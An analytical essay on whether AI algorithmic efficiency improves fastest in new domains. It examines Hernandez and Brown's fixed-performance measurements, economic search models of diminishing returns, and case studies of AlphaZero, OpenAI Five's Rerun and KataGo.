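# Do AI efficiency gains come fastest when a domain is new, and then fade?

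## What it means for an AI task to get cheaper, and the question of early speed

Training an AI system takes many arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The number needed to reach a given level of skill tends to fall over the years, as people find better network designs, training methods and ways to choose a model's size. This is algorithmic progress. It is separate from hardware progress, which increases the number of operations a chip can do per second.

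In a few tasks, most notably the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, the compute needed fell very quickly soon after the first success. Researchers may find the easiest improvements first and then run out, which would make progress generally faster in new fields than in old ones. But the same quick drop could occur without any general law if the first system was built to work regardless of efficiency, leaving plenty of waste for the next version to remove. It could also come from a burst of research effort, or from measuring over a few unusually good months. The distinction matters for projecting progress because these explanations imply different future rates.

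### Holding performance fixed

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) sets out the method that later researchers build on or dispute. The method takes a level of performance that some system has reached and measures how much training compute newer systems need to match it. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, chose the performance of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and their version put the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of newer networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the compute each one used to reach that score.

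The operation count is the number of operations per image multiplied by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took four passes at 0.39 billion. With about 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per image, the total fell by a factor of 44.

To turn a gain into a pace, divide the elapsed time by the number of doublings:

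doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(efficiency gain)

A 44x gain over seven years is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15 or 16 months (Hernandez and Brown report 16). Hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have gained 11x in the same period.

The 16-month doubling time is now a historical estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to a larger set of image classifiers and estimated that efficiency doubled roughly every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. A 16-month doubling time is also only about 1.7x a year, whereas *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year for AI capabilities more broadly.

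The 44x figure is also less certain than it looks. It covers only the final training run, not failed experiments or the search for good settings. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a correction the network makes at each stage of training), measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet reached 78.8%, practically its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x.

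That last correction bears directly on early speed because it affects only the first step of the series. Going by the dates OpenAI published for the successive record holders, efficiency rose 4.3x between AlexNet in June 2012 and GoogLeNet in September 2014, doubling every 13 months. From GoogLeNet to EfficientNet in May 2019, it doubled about every 17 months. This mild slowdown depends on when AlexNet's training is taken to stop. Counting 62 passes instead of 90 lengthens the first doubling time to nearly 18 months, which removes the slowdown.

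Short windows are misleading in the same way. In 2017 the record went from 11x in April to 21x in early July. Someone who measured only those eleven weeks would have found a doubling time under three months, even though the series was already five years old.

### Measuring progress in games

For games, researchers hold playing strength fixed, usually on the Elo scale. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the formula predicts that the stronger player's average score will be 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead therefore predicts an average score of about 64%. For comparison, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that a Go program of middling strength wins about 65% of its games against the same program with half the computing power. A 100-point difference in one game need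 not be equivalent to 100 points in another, since frequent draws in high-level chess compress its scale.

These game systems learned by self-play, meaning they trained on games against themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an especially simple version, DeepMind's AlphaZero. It starts from random settings and is given only the rules. A tree search guided by its neural network chooses the moves for both sides. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to better predict the result and the moves the search favoured, and the next games use the adjusted network. Generating the games takes most of the computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips for that and 64 newer ones to train the network.

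Sample efficiency, unlike compute efficiency, measures how little experience, in frames or games, a learner needs to reach a fixed score. A system can become more sample-efficient while using more computation overall, if it spends more on each frame. The AlexNet series contains a rough analogue. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation, so total computation fell only by a factor of 4.3.

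Hernandez and Brown applied their fixed-performance method to games and estimated that efficiency doubled about every four months in Go and every 25 days in Dota 2, against more than a year in image recognition. They did not treat the game figures as the same kind of rate, because the spans were short and the gains came more from single research groups than from a large scientific community. That caution is fair, but it leaves open why the estimated gains were so fast.

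### What "early" can refer to

A domain has an age. So does a method, and so does a level of performance, and in Go these differ by decades.

Grace's 2013 survey covered three decades of Go programs, over which they had improved by about one stone a year (a stone is a unit of handicap). Neural self-play in Go is much newer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, its knowledge came at first from databases of existing games; self-play took over with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Hernandez and Brown measured from AlphaGo Zero's strength, so the level of performance was new too. Go was an old domain by then, so the four-month doubling is evidence that the pace depends on the age of the method rather than the age of the domain.

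Dota 2 is new in more ways. Valve released the game in 2013, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues began training their system, OpenAI Five, in June 2018. It beat the world champions on 13 April 2019. The learning technique was the least novel part, since they say in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that they scaled up existing methods. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type of model that dates back at least to 1989, so when the AlexNet series began, the level of performance was new but the method was over twenty years old.

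Comparing games with photographs cannot show which age matters, or whether any of them does, because there are so few cases and so many ages to choose from.

Under the fixed-performance method, the age of a performance level always starts at zero, because measurement begins when some system first reaches that level. Everything measured afterwards is catch-up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, separates catch-up from improvement at the frontier and suggests why catch-up might be quicker. Developers can use the model that got there first to generate training data for smaller ones, and knowing that something is possible draws imitators. OpenAI compared the pattern to the "tick tock" of chip development, in which a new capability costs a great deal to reach and refined versions then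 get much cheaper. If this pattern is the main reason for quick savings, they have little to do with a field being young and should follow every new record, in old domains too.

The method also misses any efficiency gains made before its starting point, and Hernandez and Brown think these were large. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 network that played Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. For brute-force search, an older approach, the factor would be astronomical. They conclude that efficiency on a capability may often improve faster before anyone has demonstrated it than after. This argument deserves only modest weight because it relies on a limiting case and a guessed number.

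### Slower by which measure?

Even if the dates are settled, whether progress then slows depends on the units used to measure it. As Grace put it, "Progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure."

Her example was chess. If a chess program's speed doubles ten times, the number of positions it examines rises 1,024-fold, and each doubling adds more positions than all the earlier ones combined. Search depth, measured in moves ahead, grows much more slowly. Grace cites an estimate by Levy and Newborn (1991) that each extra level takes a sixfold increase in speed, so the ten doublings add just under four levels, at an even pace. In 1970s experiments with a program called Belle, each extra level added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and fewer above that. The same series of speedups therefore produces accelerating progress when measured in positions,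 steady progress in depth and, for a strong program, slowing progress in Elo.

Percentages mislead in a similar way. Progress in machine translation seemed to Grace to have slowed when measured by percentage accuracy, but an improvement from 90% to 91% arguably helps a user more than one from 30% to 31%.

Reaching AlexNet's level took 3.1 teraflop/s-days of compute in 2012, 0.71 in 2014 and 0.069 in 2019, where one teraflop/s-day is a day's work at a trillion operations per second. Almost four-fifths of the total saving came in the first third of the period. That looks like an early surge, but the doubling time for efficiency hardly changed. Any series with a constant doubling time shows this pattern in raw compute, because the first halving saves half of the original compute and the second saves only a quarter.

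The choice of performance level matters at least as much. Erdil and Besiroglu used their statistical model to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves, counting only the system's single best guess, which is a stricter test than allowing five. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, and 0.67 months at 88%, which was near the best result then available without extra training data. Algorithms look unimportant at an easy level because old designs could reach it with somewhat more compute. At a hard level, the old designs might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to new ideas. Systems reached the hard levels most recently, so comparing a new record with an old one can show faster progress on the new one even if researchers worked at the same pace throughout. The model can't be used to detect a slowdown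 either, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of improvement, and they warn that their data were too thin to test that assumption.

Hernandez and Brown had considered the same problem and found it to be smaller. At the performance level of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, efficiency doubled every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. They measured this directly, but with only one pair of networks, while the 0.67-month figure is a model's estimate at the edge of its data.

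Some improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compare two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the increase came from the larger training run rather than a new invention. A field with growing compute budgets will therefore show rising efficiency from an old idea, and if those budgets level off, the measured gains will fade even if new ideas keep coming at the same rate. For the same reason, the measured gain can depend on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the extra compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 results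 may differ from the compute 2024 algorithms would save in reproducing 2020 results.

For training compute, a slowdown most naturally means that efficiency takes longer to double at a fixed level of performance. This definition at least avoids the illusion that comes from counting raw savings, but it is still a choice. Grace advised choosing the measure to suit the purpose. For someone asking whether self-improvement could accelerate, she thought the interesting measure of output was probably the one already used for the inputs.

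## Theory: why improvement might be fast at first and slow later

Economists modeled how easy ideas run out in farming and manufacturing long before anyone applied the same mathematics to neural networks. They treat each experiment as a random draw from a pool of possible designs, and a draw counts only if it beats the best design so far.

If the pool never changes, each of the first *n* draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the *n*th draw sets a record is 1/*n*. The second experiment has a 50% chance of being an improvement, the tenth 10% and the hundredth 1%. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, adds up these chances and gets an expected total of about ln *n* + 0.58 records. A hundred experiments produce about five records, counting the first, and the next nine hundred produce only about two more. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this result.

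Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, explain why the waits between records lengthen. If the current best design is better than 90% of the pool, beating it takes ten draws on average. The next record will typically be better than 95% of the pool, and beating that takes twenty. They prove that in the long run the gaps between records grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time.

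### From records to costs

Efficiency depends on how large each improvement is, as well as on how often new records are set. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) used random search to explain why unit costs in manufacturing tend to fall as a power of the number of units made. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a short derivation of this result.

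Let the cost of each new design fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and call the current cost *c*. The chance that a new draw is cheaper is then *c*. When it is cheaper, it saves *c*/2 on average, so the expected saving per trial is about *c*²/2. Halving the cost makes the next improvement half as likely and half as large. The exact average after *t* trials is

c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

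and each halving of cost takes twice as many trials as the one before.

The exponent depends on the pool of designs. If the share of designs cheaper than *c* shrinks like *c*^γ as *c* approaches zero, cost eventually falls as *t*^(−1/γ), so a larger γ means slower progress. Progress is slower still when parts interact. If changing one part means changing *d* parts in total, the exponent becomes 1/(γd), because a change now has to lower the combined cost of all *d* parts. In manufacturing, cost commonly falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which is an exponent of about one third.

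The power law isn't guaranteed, though. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) treats crop breeding as draws from an exponential distribution of yields. On average, the *n*th draw then adds 1/*n* as much as the first, so the best yield grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

Search also doesn't always produce a visible surge. Muth noted that his theory allows initial rates of improvement smaller than the power law would give. In McNerney and colleagues' version with interacting parts, cost is proportional to (1 + *t*/*t*₀)^(−1/γd), where *t*₀ is longer for designs with more parts. If the number of trials a year is constant, the percentage rate of improvement stays almost flat until *t* is comparable to *t*₀, then begins to fade. A complicated system could therefore improve steadily for years before anyone noticed diminishing returns.

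### Cumulative effort and calendar time

Trials are a measure of research effort, and efficiency is the inverse of cost. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relation between the two with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With suitable units, this is

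E = K^r

where *E* is efficiency and *K* is all the research effort so far. Muth's search with evenly spread costs gives *r* = 1 once the trials are numerous, and the common manufacturing figure corresponds to *r* of about one third. Eth and Davidson think *r* for AI software is probably above 1.

Take *r* = 2 and let researchers put in the same effort every year, starting from nothing.

| Period | Growth in cumulative effort | Efficiency gain | Doubling time |
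|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to 2 | 2x | 4x | 6 months |
| Year 2 to 3 | 1.5x | 2.25x | 10 months |
| Year 5 to 6 | 1.2x | 1.44x | 1.9 years |
| Year 10 to 11 | 1.1x | 1.21x | 3.6 years |

The returns parameter is the same in every row. The doubling time lengthens from six months to more than three and a half years only because the accumulated work takes longer to double, from one year after the first year to ten years after the tenth. In *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the electricity sector, a given number of additional sales likewise cuts the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one.

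If cumulative effort doubles every year, efficiency rises 4x a year, whether the field is two years old or fifty. Ideas still get harder to find, since each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, but the work grows fast enough to compensate. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a search model to explain a real case of this kind, in which US research employment had risen sixfold over four decades while productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

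In general, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is *r* times that of cumulative effort. A slowdown in calendar time can therefore come from a fall in *r* or from slower growth in cumulative effort, and we can't tell which from the efficiency data alone. For the same reason, a steady doubling time is weak evidence that a field has plenty of easy ideas left.

Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so research effort grows as efficiency improves. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency would take 35% longer than the last. At *r* = 3, each would take 37% less time than the last, until *r* fell, perhaps because the software was nearing physical limits. Research has diminishing returns in both cases, but progress slows from the start only in the first.

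Eth and Davidson call most of their support for the law speculative or indirect. They rely on manufacturing curves, in which the input is cumulative production rather than research, and on the long-run growth of whole economies. They still prefer the law to the main alternatives.

Erdil and Sevilla have a more specific objection to the underlying search models. If the sampling rate is constant, the time between records should grow by that factor of 2.7, but in their data on video-game speedruns and machine-learning benchmarks it stays roughly constant or lengthens slowly. Exponential growth in the number of attempts would remove the conflict. The economist Charles Jones gets that growth by assuming that researchers combine ideas, since *N* ideas have 2^*N* possible combinations. Erdil and Sevilla reply that someone free to choose both the distribution and the sampling rate can fit any series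 of records.

That reply is right, and it means that we have to measure effort separately. Krug recounts how the statistician Yang did this for Olympic records, trying to explain their frequency by growth in the population that athletes come from. Yang put that growth at about 8% between Games, which would produce a record in a given event at only about 7% of Games. Records were actually much more frequent, so more attempts could not be the whole explanation. Later researchers modelled athletes who were themselves improving.

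### Other routes to a fast start

If early progress is fast because the easy ideas haven't run out yet, the doubling time at constant effort should lengthen gradually, roughly in proportion to the field's accumulated work. The gains should come from many separate improvements and remain after someone has tidied up the first system. They should also appear in new fields generally, including those that weren't chosen for their fast progress.

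If the first system was unoptimised, most of the efficiency gain would instead come in one or two steps, and its size would depend on how wasteful the first team had been. Retraining the original system with modest care would remove much of this gain, just as stopping AlexNet's training early removed the apparent slowdown in the image-recognition series. If the first system was already efficient, there would be no early surge, even if the field was new.

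The effects of a jump in effort are harder to tell apart from those of a young field. Suppose a field gets one unit of effort a year for ten years, then ten units a year as interest rises. Cumulative effort goes from 10 to 20 to 30, and with *r* = 2 efficiency rises 4x in the first year after the jump and 2.25x in the second, the same gains as a brand-new field in the table above. In Krug's formula for records, the chance that a year's attempts include a new record is that year's share of all attempts ever made, so the jump raises it from one in eleven to one in two. In practice the gains would be smaller because of what economists call "stepping on toes", the loss from many people working on the same problem at once. The two accounts differ on timing. If effort is responsible, fast progress should begin when researchers and money arrive, however old the field is, and a new field that nobody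 works on should barely improve.

Ideas imported from older fields can also make a new domain appear to improve quickly. Evenson and Kislev describe applied research as closing the gap between basic knowledge and the technology in use. The wider the gap, the more likely a trial is to succeed, and in the extreme case every search finds something better. They think such cases are rare because people will already have taken the obvious gains, but a domain that researchers have only just taken up may be an exception. If borrowing is the cause, the early improvements should be techniques that were first used elsewhere. Progress should then settle at the pace of the fields that supply them, and it may never stop. In Evenson and Kislev's model, if basic knowledge advances steadily and the amount of applied research stays constant, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate as basic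 knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap but doesn't change that long-run rate.

This also makes it harder to say what counts as cumulative effort. If a new field starts with the equivalent of ten years of usable work from neighbouring fields, its first year at constant effort brings a gain of only 1.21x, with no early surge. Leaving that inherited work out of *K* makes the same law predict a much faster start.

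A hard limit on efficiency produces a different kind of slowdown. Jovanovic (1995) gives a learning curve popular in economics and psychology, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the remaining distance from a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 16 times the starting efficiency and the distance halves every year. The gains in the first three years are then 8.5x, 1.44x and 1.15x, and efficiency never quite completes a fourth doubling. Under *E* = *K*^r, efficiency can always double again if *K* grows enough. Erdil and Sevilla distinguish the two cases by how quickly the percentage improvements between successive records shrink. If they shrink faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of the record, they add up to a finite total and the series has a limit. There is no limit if they shrink more slowly, as they did in the machine-learning benchmarks Erdil and Sevilla fitted.

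All of these accounts depend on there being an early surge, and there may not be one. People write about Go and Dota 2 partly because the numbers were striking. Eth and Davidson cite a broader survey, by Sherry and Thompson, of algorithms across computer science, applied to very large problems. Nearly half of the algorithm classes had hardly improved in several decades, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year. Because rates vary this much, someone who picks out the fastest cases will find very rapid improvement even if a domain's age has no effect.

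Short windows add to the problem because improvement is often uneven. In McNerney and colleagues' simulations, when one component of a technology is hard to improve, the technology's cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply after a rare improvement to that component. Progress measured over the drop alone looks extraordinarily fast, and it will almost certainly look slower over the next window. If selection explains the early advantage, that advantage should disappear when fields are chosen before looking at their speed, and the fast cases should move back towards the ordinary rate when measured over longer windows.

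Several of these causes could easily operate in the same field. Within a few months, a team that reaches a new level at great expense can leave inefficiencies in its system, attract imitators and get written about. Separating these effects would require efficiency figures, a record of how much effort people put in, and a careful rerun of the first system.

### New methods in old domains

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) emphasises that Muth's search takes place in a fixed pool of designs. A new method provides another pool to search, so the search can find improvements again in a domain where progress seemed to be over.

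Evenson and Kislev found this in the history of sugarcane breeding in Barbados. A research station there had been growing seedlings from random crossings since 1880 and selecting the best. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and then another important one and three minor ones by 1939. In 1929 the station began crossing plants to get the traits it wanted. That programme produced 14 important varieties in its first ten years.

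More work on the new programme can't explain the difference, because Evenson and Kislev also counted the seedlings tested. The new method needed 1,800 seedlings per successful variety for its first five varieties and 2,700 for the next nine. Over the same years, at the same station, the old method needed 13,000. The new method's returns diminished almost from the start, but it was still nearly five times as productive as the old one. This is only one crop at one station, but few histories of technology include such a clean comparison.

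The same pattern would look less tidy in a series of efficiency records, because a new method often starts out worse than the old one. Suppose an old method has had ten years of constant effort and a new one has had one year, with *r* = 2 for each and one unit of effort a year going to both. Let the new method begin at a quarter of the old one's efficiency. A year later, the new method has improved 4x and the old one only 1.21x, but the old one is still ahead, so the record rises only 1.21x. The new method takes the lead the following year, and the record rises 1.86x. The next two yearly gains are 1.78x and 1.56x, and they keep falling after that.

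When a new method overtakes an old one, progress plotted on a logarithmic scale forms an S-curve that is slow at first, then steep, then flat. The new method's fastest year doesn't appear in the record of the best available method because it came before the overtaking. If another method arrives before the curve flattens, a second S-curve overlaps the first. New methods that arrive regularly can keep the overall trend close to a steady exponential, even though each one has diminishing returns, while irregular arrivals produce bursts and plateaus.

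Progress on an old method can also resume after it stops. Evenson and Kislev treat a method as exhausted when the expected benefit of another trial is less than its cost, because people then stop searching. Cheaper trials can make the search worthwhile again. Much of the cost of a trial in AI is computing, so falling hardware prices could revive a line of work without any new idea.

The S-curve account is easy to misuse because, after the fact, someone can attribute any acceleration to a new method and any slowdown to that method's ageing. Erdil and Sevilla objected to much the same flexibility in the search models. A sudden improvement may instead come from progress on a single hard-to-improve component, as in McNerney and colleagues' model. The account can be tested when there is independent evidence of when the method arrived, as there is for the change in Barbados in 1929.

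## Go, Dota 2 and other games: successive systems compared at equal strength

Self-play in Go has a clear starting date of October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues posted a preprint on its successor, AlphaZero, that December. Within about two years, researchers outside DeepMind had rebuilt the method to use far less compute. OpenAI trained a champion Dota 2 system, then retrained it from scratch with a fifth of the compute. The claim that efficiency improves fastest at the start relies heavily on these few training runs, and the rates depend a good deal on how they are calculated.

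### AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

An earlier OpenAI analysis had estimated that AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also caught up before its run ended, after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two ratios:

4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) ≈ 8

An 8x gain is three doublings. They put the systems about a year apart, which gives the four-month doubling time.

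Converting steps into compute this way is reasonable. In the preprint's Go run, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of AlphaGo after 24% of the training steps (165,000) and 24% of the training time (eight of 34 hours).

The dates are less certain. Hernandez and Brown cite the journal article on AlphaZero, which came out in 2018. If we use the preprint instead, only two months separate AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the doubling time falls to about 20 days. That is probably too short, because peer review would have delayed AlphaGo Zero's publication in *Nature*. The preprint and the article may also describe different Go runs. The preprint reports 34 hours on 5,000 chips, while Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives about 41 chip-years for the run in the later article, or three days on the same number of chips.

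It is also unclear what "AlphaGo Zero level" means. In the preprint, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Zero for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to pass the 2016 AlphaGo, and that they did not try to reproduce this. Hernandez and Brown don't specify which version they used for the 4.4x. If the compute figure is for the long run and the strength figure is for the three-day version, part of the 8x only reflects the difference between two versions of AlphaGo Zero.

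Silver and colleagues designed AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, not to save compute, so they removed features that only suited Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't, yet it was still slightly stronger, according to *Learning to Play*. Silver and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a new network win at least 55% of its games against the current best before generating training games. AlphaZero instead keeps updating a single network and uses it immediately. Dropping this test may have saved a lot of compute, but they didn't test the changes one at a time, so we can't tell.

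### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

The Dota comparison has better records. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (each is a thousand teraflop/s-days) and that a second run, called Rerun, used 150 ± 5. OpenAI Five therefore used about 5 times as much compute as Rerun, or between 4.6 and 5.7 times at the ends of the error ranges. Rerun ended on 12 June 2019, 60 days after the match against the world champions on 13 April, which gives Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 25 days.

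The original run used so much compute partly because the task kept changing. Berner and colleagues started with a simplified game and gradually added its mechanics. They also revised the network and training settings along the way, and Valve regularly updated Dota's rules and characters. Restarting training after each change would have taken too much compute. OpenAI said that after the 2018 world championship it had already dedicated most of the project's compute to a single model, so it could only use more by training that model for longer.

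To keep training the same model through changes, the team used a method it called surgery. When a change added a new input, for example, they enlarged the trained network so that it still made the same choices, then resumed training so that it could learn to use the new input. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, including for a switch to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

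Rerun trained the original system again from random weights, using the same algorithm and the final game version, network design and settings from the start. Without the changes made during the original run, training took four-fifths less compute. This comparison is close to the test that the previous section proposed for an unoptimised first system.

The 5x figure understates the gain at equal strength. Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five by the time the team stopped training it, so it must have drawn level earlier. Surgery seems to have done lasting damage, since the original model plateaued below the level that Rerun reached. But Hernandez and Brown caution that some of the original compute went on keeping up with Valve's changes to the game, and that they can't pin down how much. A team training on a changing game would need that extra compute whatever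 its algorithm.

I would be misleading to call the original run badly managed.

Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major surgery would have lengthened the project from ten months to 40. They also point out that nobody could have started with Rerun, because the final code and settings were based on lessons from the first run.

If the team found its improvements during the original run, the gain should be measured from the start of that run, on 30 June 2018. Rerun began 322 days later, on 18 May 2019, so a 5x gain means a doubling time of about four and a half months. That is roughly the rate Hernandez and Brown give for Go, while using the preprint date for Go gives roughly their rate for Dota. In both games the choice of dates changes the estimated rate by a factor of five or six, so their warning that these are short spans from single laboratories is, if anything,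 too mild.

Rerun could also have used less compute. Its batch, the amount of experience behind each update of the network, was eight times the size of the baseline in the team's smaller experiments. Early in training, a batch that size reached a given skill level only 2.5 times sooner, so it took about 3.2 times as much compute. With a smaller batch and a longer training run, the team might have recorded a further saving without any new technique, although Berner and colleagues expected the difference in compute to shrink later in training.

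### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 V100 GPUs (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, passed ELF's strength after 19 days on about 27 of the same chips. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less. Wu also estimated the computation used in self-play from the size of each network and the number of times it evaluated a position, and again got a ratio of about 50. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in three matches of 400 games, so the comparison slightly understates its advantage.

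To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one component at a time. The factors below show how much more training time was needed to reach the same strength without each component.

| Component | Factor | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | 1.37x | New |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1.25x | New |
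| Global pooling | 1.60x | Similar to earlier work in image classification |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30x | Facebook's Go program Darkforest, 2016 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65x | Similar to a Go program that learned from human games, 2018 |
| Go-specific features and shortcuts | 1.55x | Earlier Go programs |

Playout cap randomisation deals with a conflict between the network's two tasks, suggesting moves and predicting the winner. Learning to suggest good moves requires deep searches, and AlphaZero used 800 playouts (trips down the search tree) on every move. Learning to predict the winner benefits from many quick games, because each game supplies only one result. Wu gave a random quarter of turns a full search, eventually of 1,000 playouts, and the rest a fast search of 200, and used only the full searches for training. The average is 400 playouts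 a turn, half of AlphaZero's figure, so games finish sooner while the searches used for training are deeper.

Policy target pruning separates exploration from learning. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's suggestions so that the search will sometimes try unlikely moves. A good move can look bad at first glance, and the search then abandons it too early. Once the search has tried a move, KataGo therefore guarantees it a minimum number of playouts,

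n = √(2 × P × N)

where *P* is the probability that the network, with the noise added, gives the move and *N* is the total number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four playouts out of 600. Most such moves really are bad, and AlphaZero's procedure would train the network to imitate the wasted playouts. KataGo subtracts them from the training target unless the move turned out well.

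Global pooling changes the network's architecture. A convolutional layer uses information from only a small neighbourhood of each point on the board. Pooling computes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them back into the network, so its assessment of one corner can depend on a fight in another.

The extra predictions make each game more informative. If a player loses because one group of stones died, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board mattered. A network that also has to predict the owner of every point gets a large error at the points where the group died. Predicting the opponent's next move adds more training signal with almost no extra computation. The Go-specific features give the network facts that AlphaZero had to learn, such as whether a player can capture a group by a ladder, a long forced sequence of threats.

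Four of the six improvements had close precedents, and together they account for a factor of 5.3, compared with 1.7 for the two new ones. Most of the measured gain therefore came from existing ideas, which fits the explanation that new fields improve quickly by borrowing. KataGo also counts against the idea that fast improvement always requires a burst of effort, since Wu is the sole author and used fewer than 30 GPUs at a time, though he built on the work of volunteer projects.

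Improvements that are easy to find can still be hard to confirm. Global pooling, target pruning and predicting the opponent's reply all had little effect early in training and helped more later, so someone who tried them in a short experiment might have given up on them.

Some of the saving also came from a difference in aims. DeepMind deliberately left out knowledge specific to Go, and Wu put some of it back. The Go-specific features and the predictions of score and ownership together contribute a factor of 2.6. That part of the saving was possible more because AlphaZero was designed to be general than because self-play was new.

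The six factors multiply to 9.1x, which leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1x is probably too low, because several components were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation. Some may also come from ELF's use of 1,600 playouts on every move, four times KataGo's eventual average. Wu's tests only tried fixed numbers up to 600. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it during training, but Wu ran no ablation to measure the effect. By his formula for computation per position, the first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much as the final one.

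The size of KataGo's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Against Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also reproduced DeepMind's method, the advantage was about 10x instead of 50x. That comparison is also rough, because Leela Zero lost time to bugs in the first 10–15% of its run and later benefited from ELF's games, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate those games.

We can still estimate a rough rate by treating each replication as a stand-in for the method of December 2017. Wu first reported KataGo in 2019, between 13 and 24 months later. A 50x gain then implies a doubling time of two to four months, and a 10x gain implies four to seven. If the gain was 50x, Go efficiency was still improving one or two years after AlphaZero at least as fast as Hernandez and Brown's estimate. If it was 10x, progress may have slowed a little, but we can't tell from this evidence which happened.

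### Go after 2020

KataGo continued to improve, but much of that improvement came with far more computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) puts the first KataGo result at 513 V100 GPU-days and the later networks at over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 29 times as much. The later networks are much stronger, and the best can compete with top professionals without search.

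These figures measure strength and total compute. To measure efficiency, someone would have to train with the later methods only until the program matched ELF OpenGo, then compare the compute used with 1.4 GPU-years. That run might need a tenth as much compute or nearly the same amount, and the total of 15,000 GPU-days, which is 29 times larger, is compatible with either. Whether Go's efficiency at fixed strength continued to rise through 2026 therefore remains an open question, and the growth in total compute is not evidence that the early gains had run out.

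Wang and colleagues' main result also shows a weakness in comparing systems at equal strength. They trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. One of them took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it loses to human amateurs. If beating KataGo were the only test, this would count as an efficiency gain of more than 700x.

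Any comparison that relies on a single opponent could overstate a program's strength. The error would be obvious if amateurs could beat the program, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. Wu partly avoided this problem by rating KataGo against many versions of Leela Zero as well as ELF. The evidence that Rerun is stronger than the original OpenAI Five is mainly its record against that system, which had played thousands of public games in which people looked for weaknesses.

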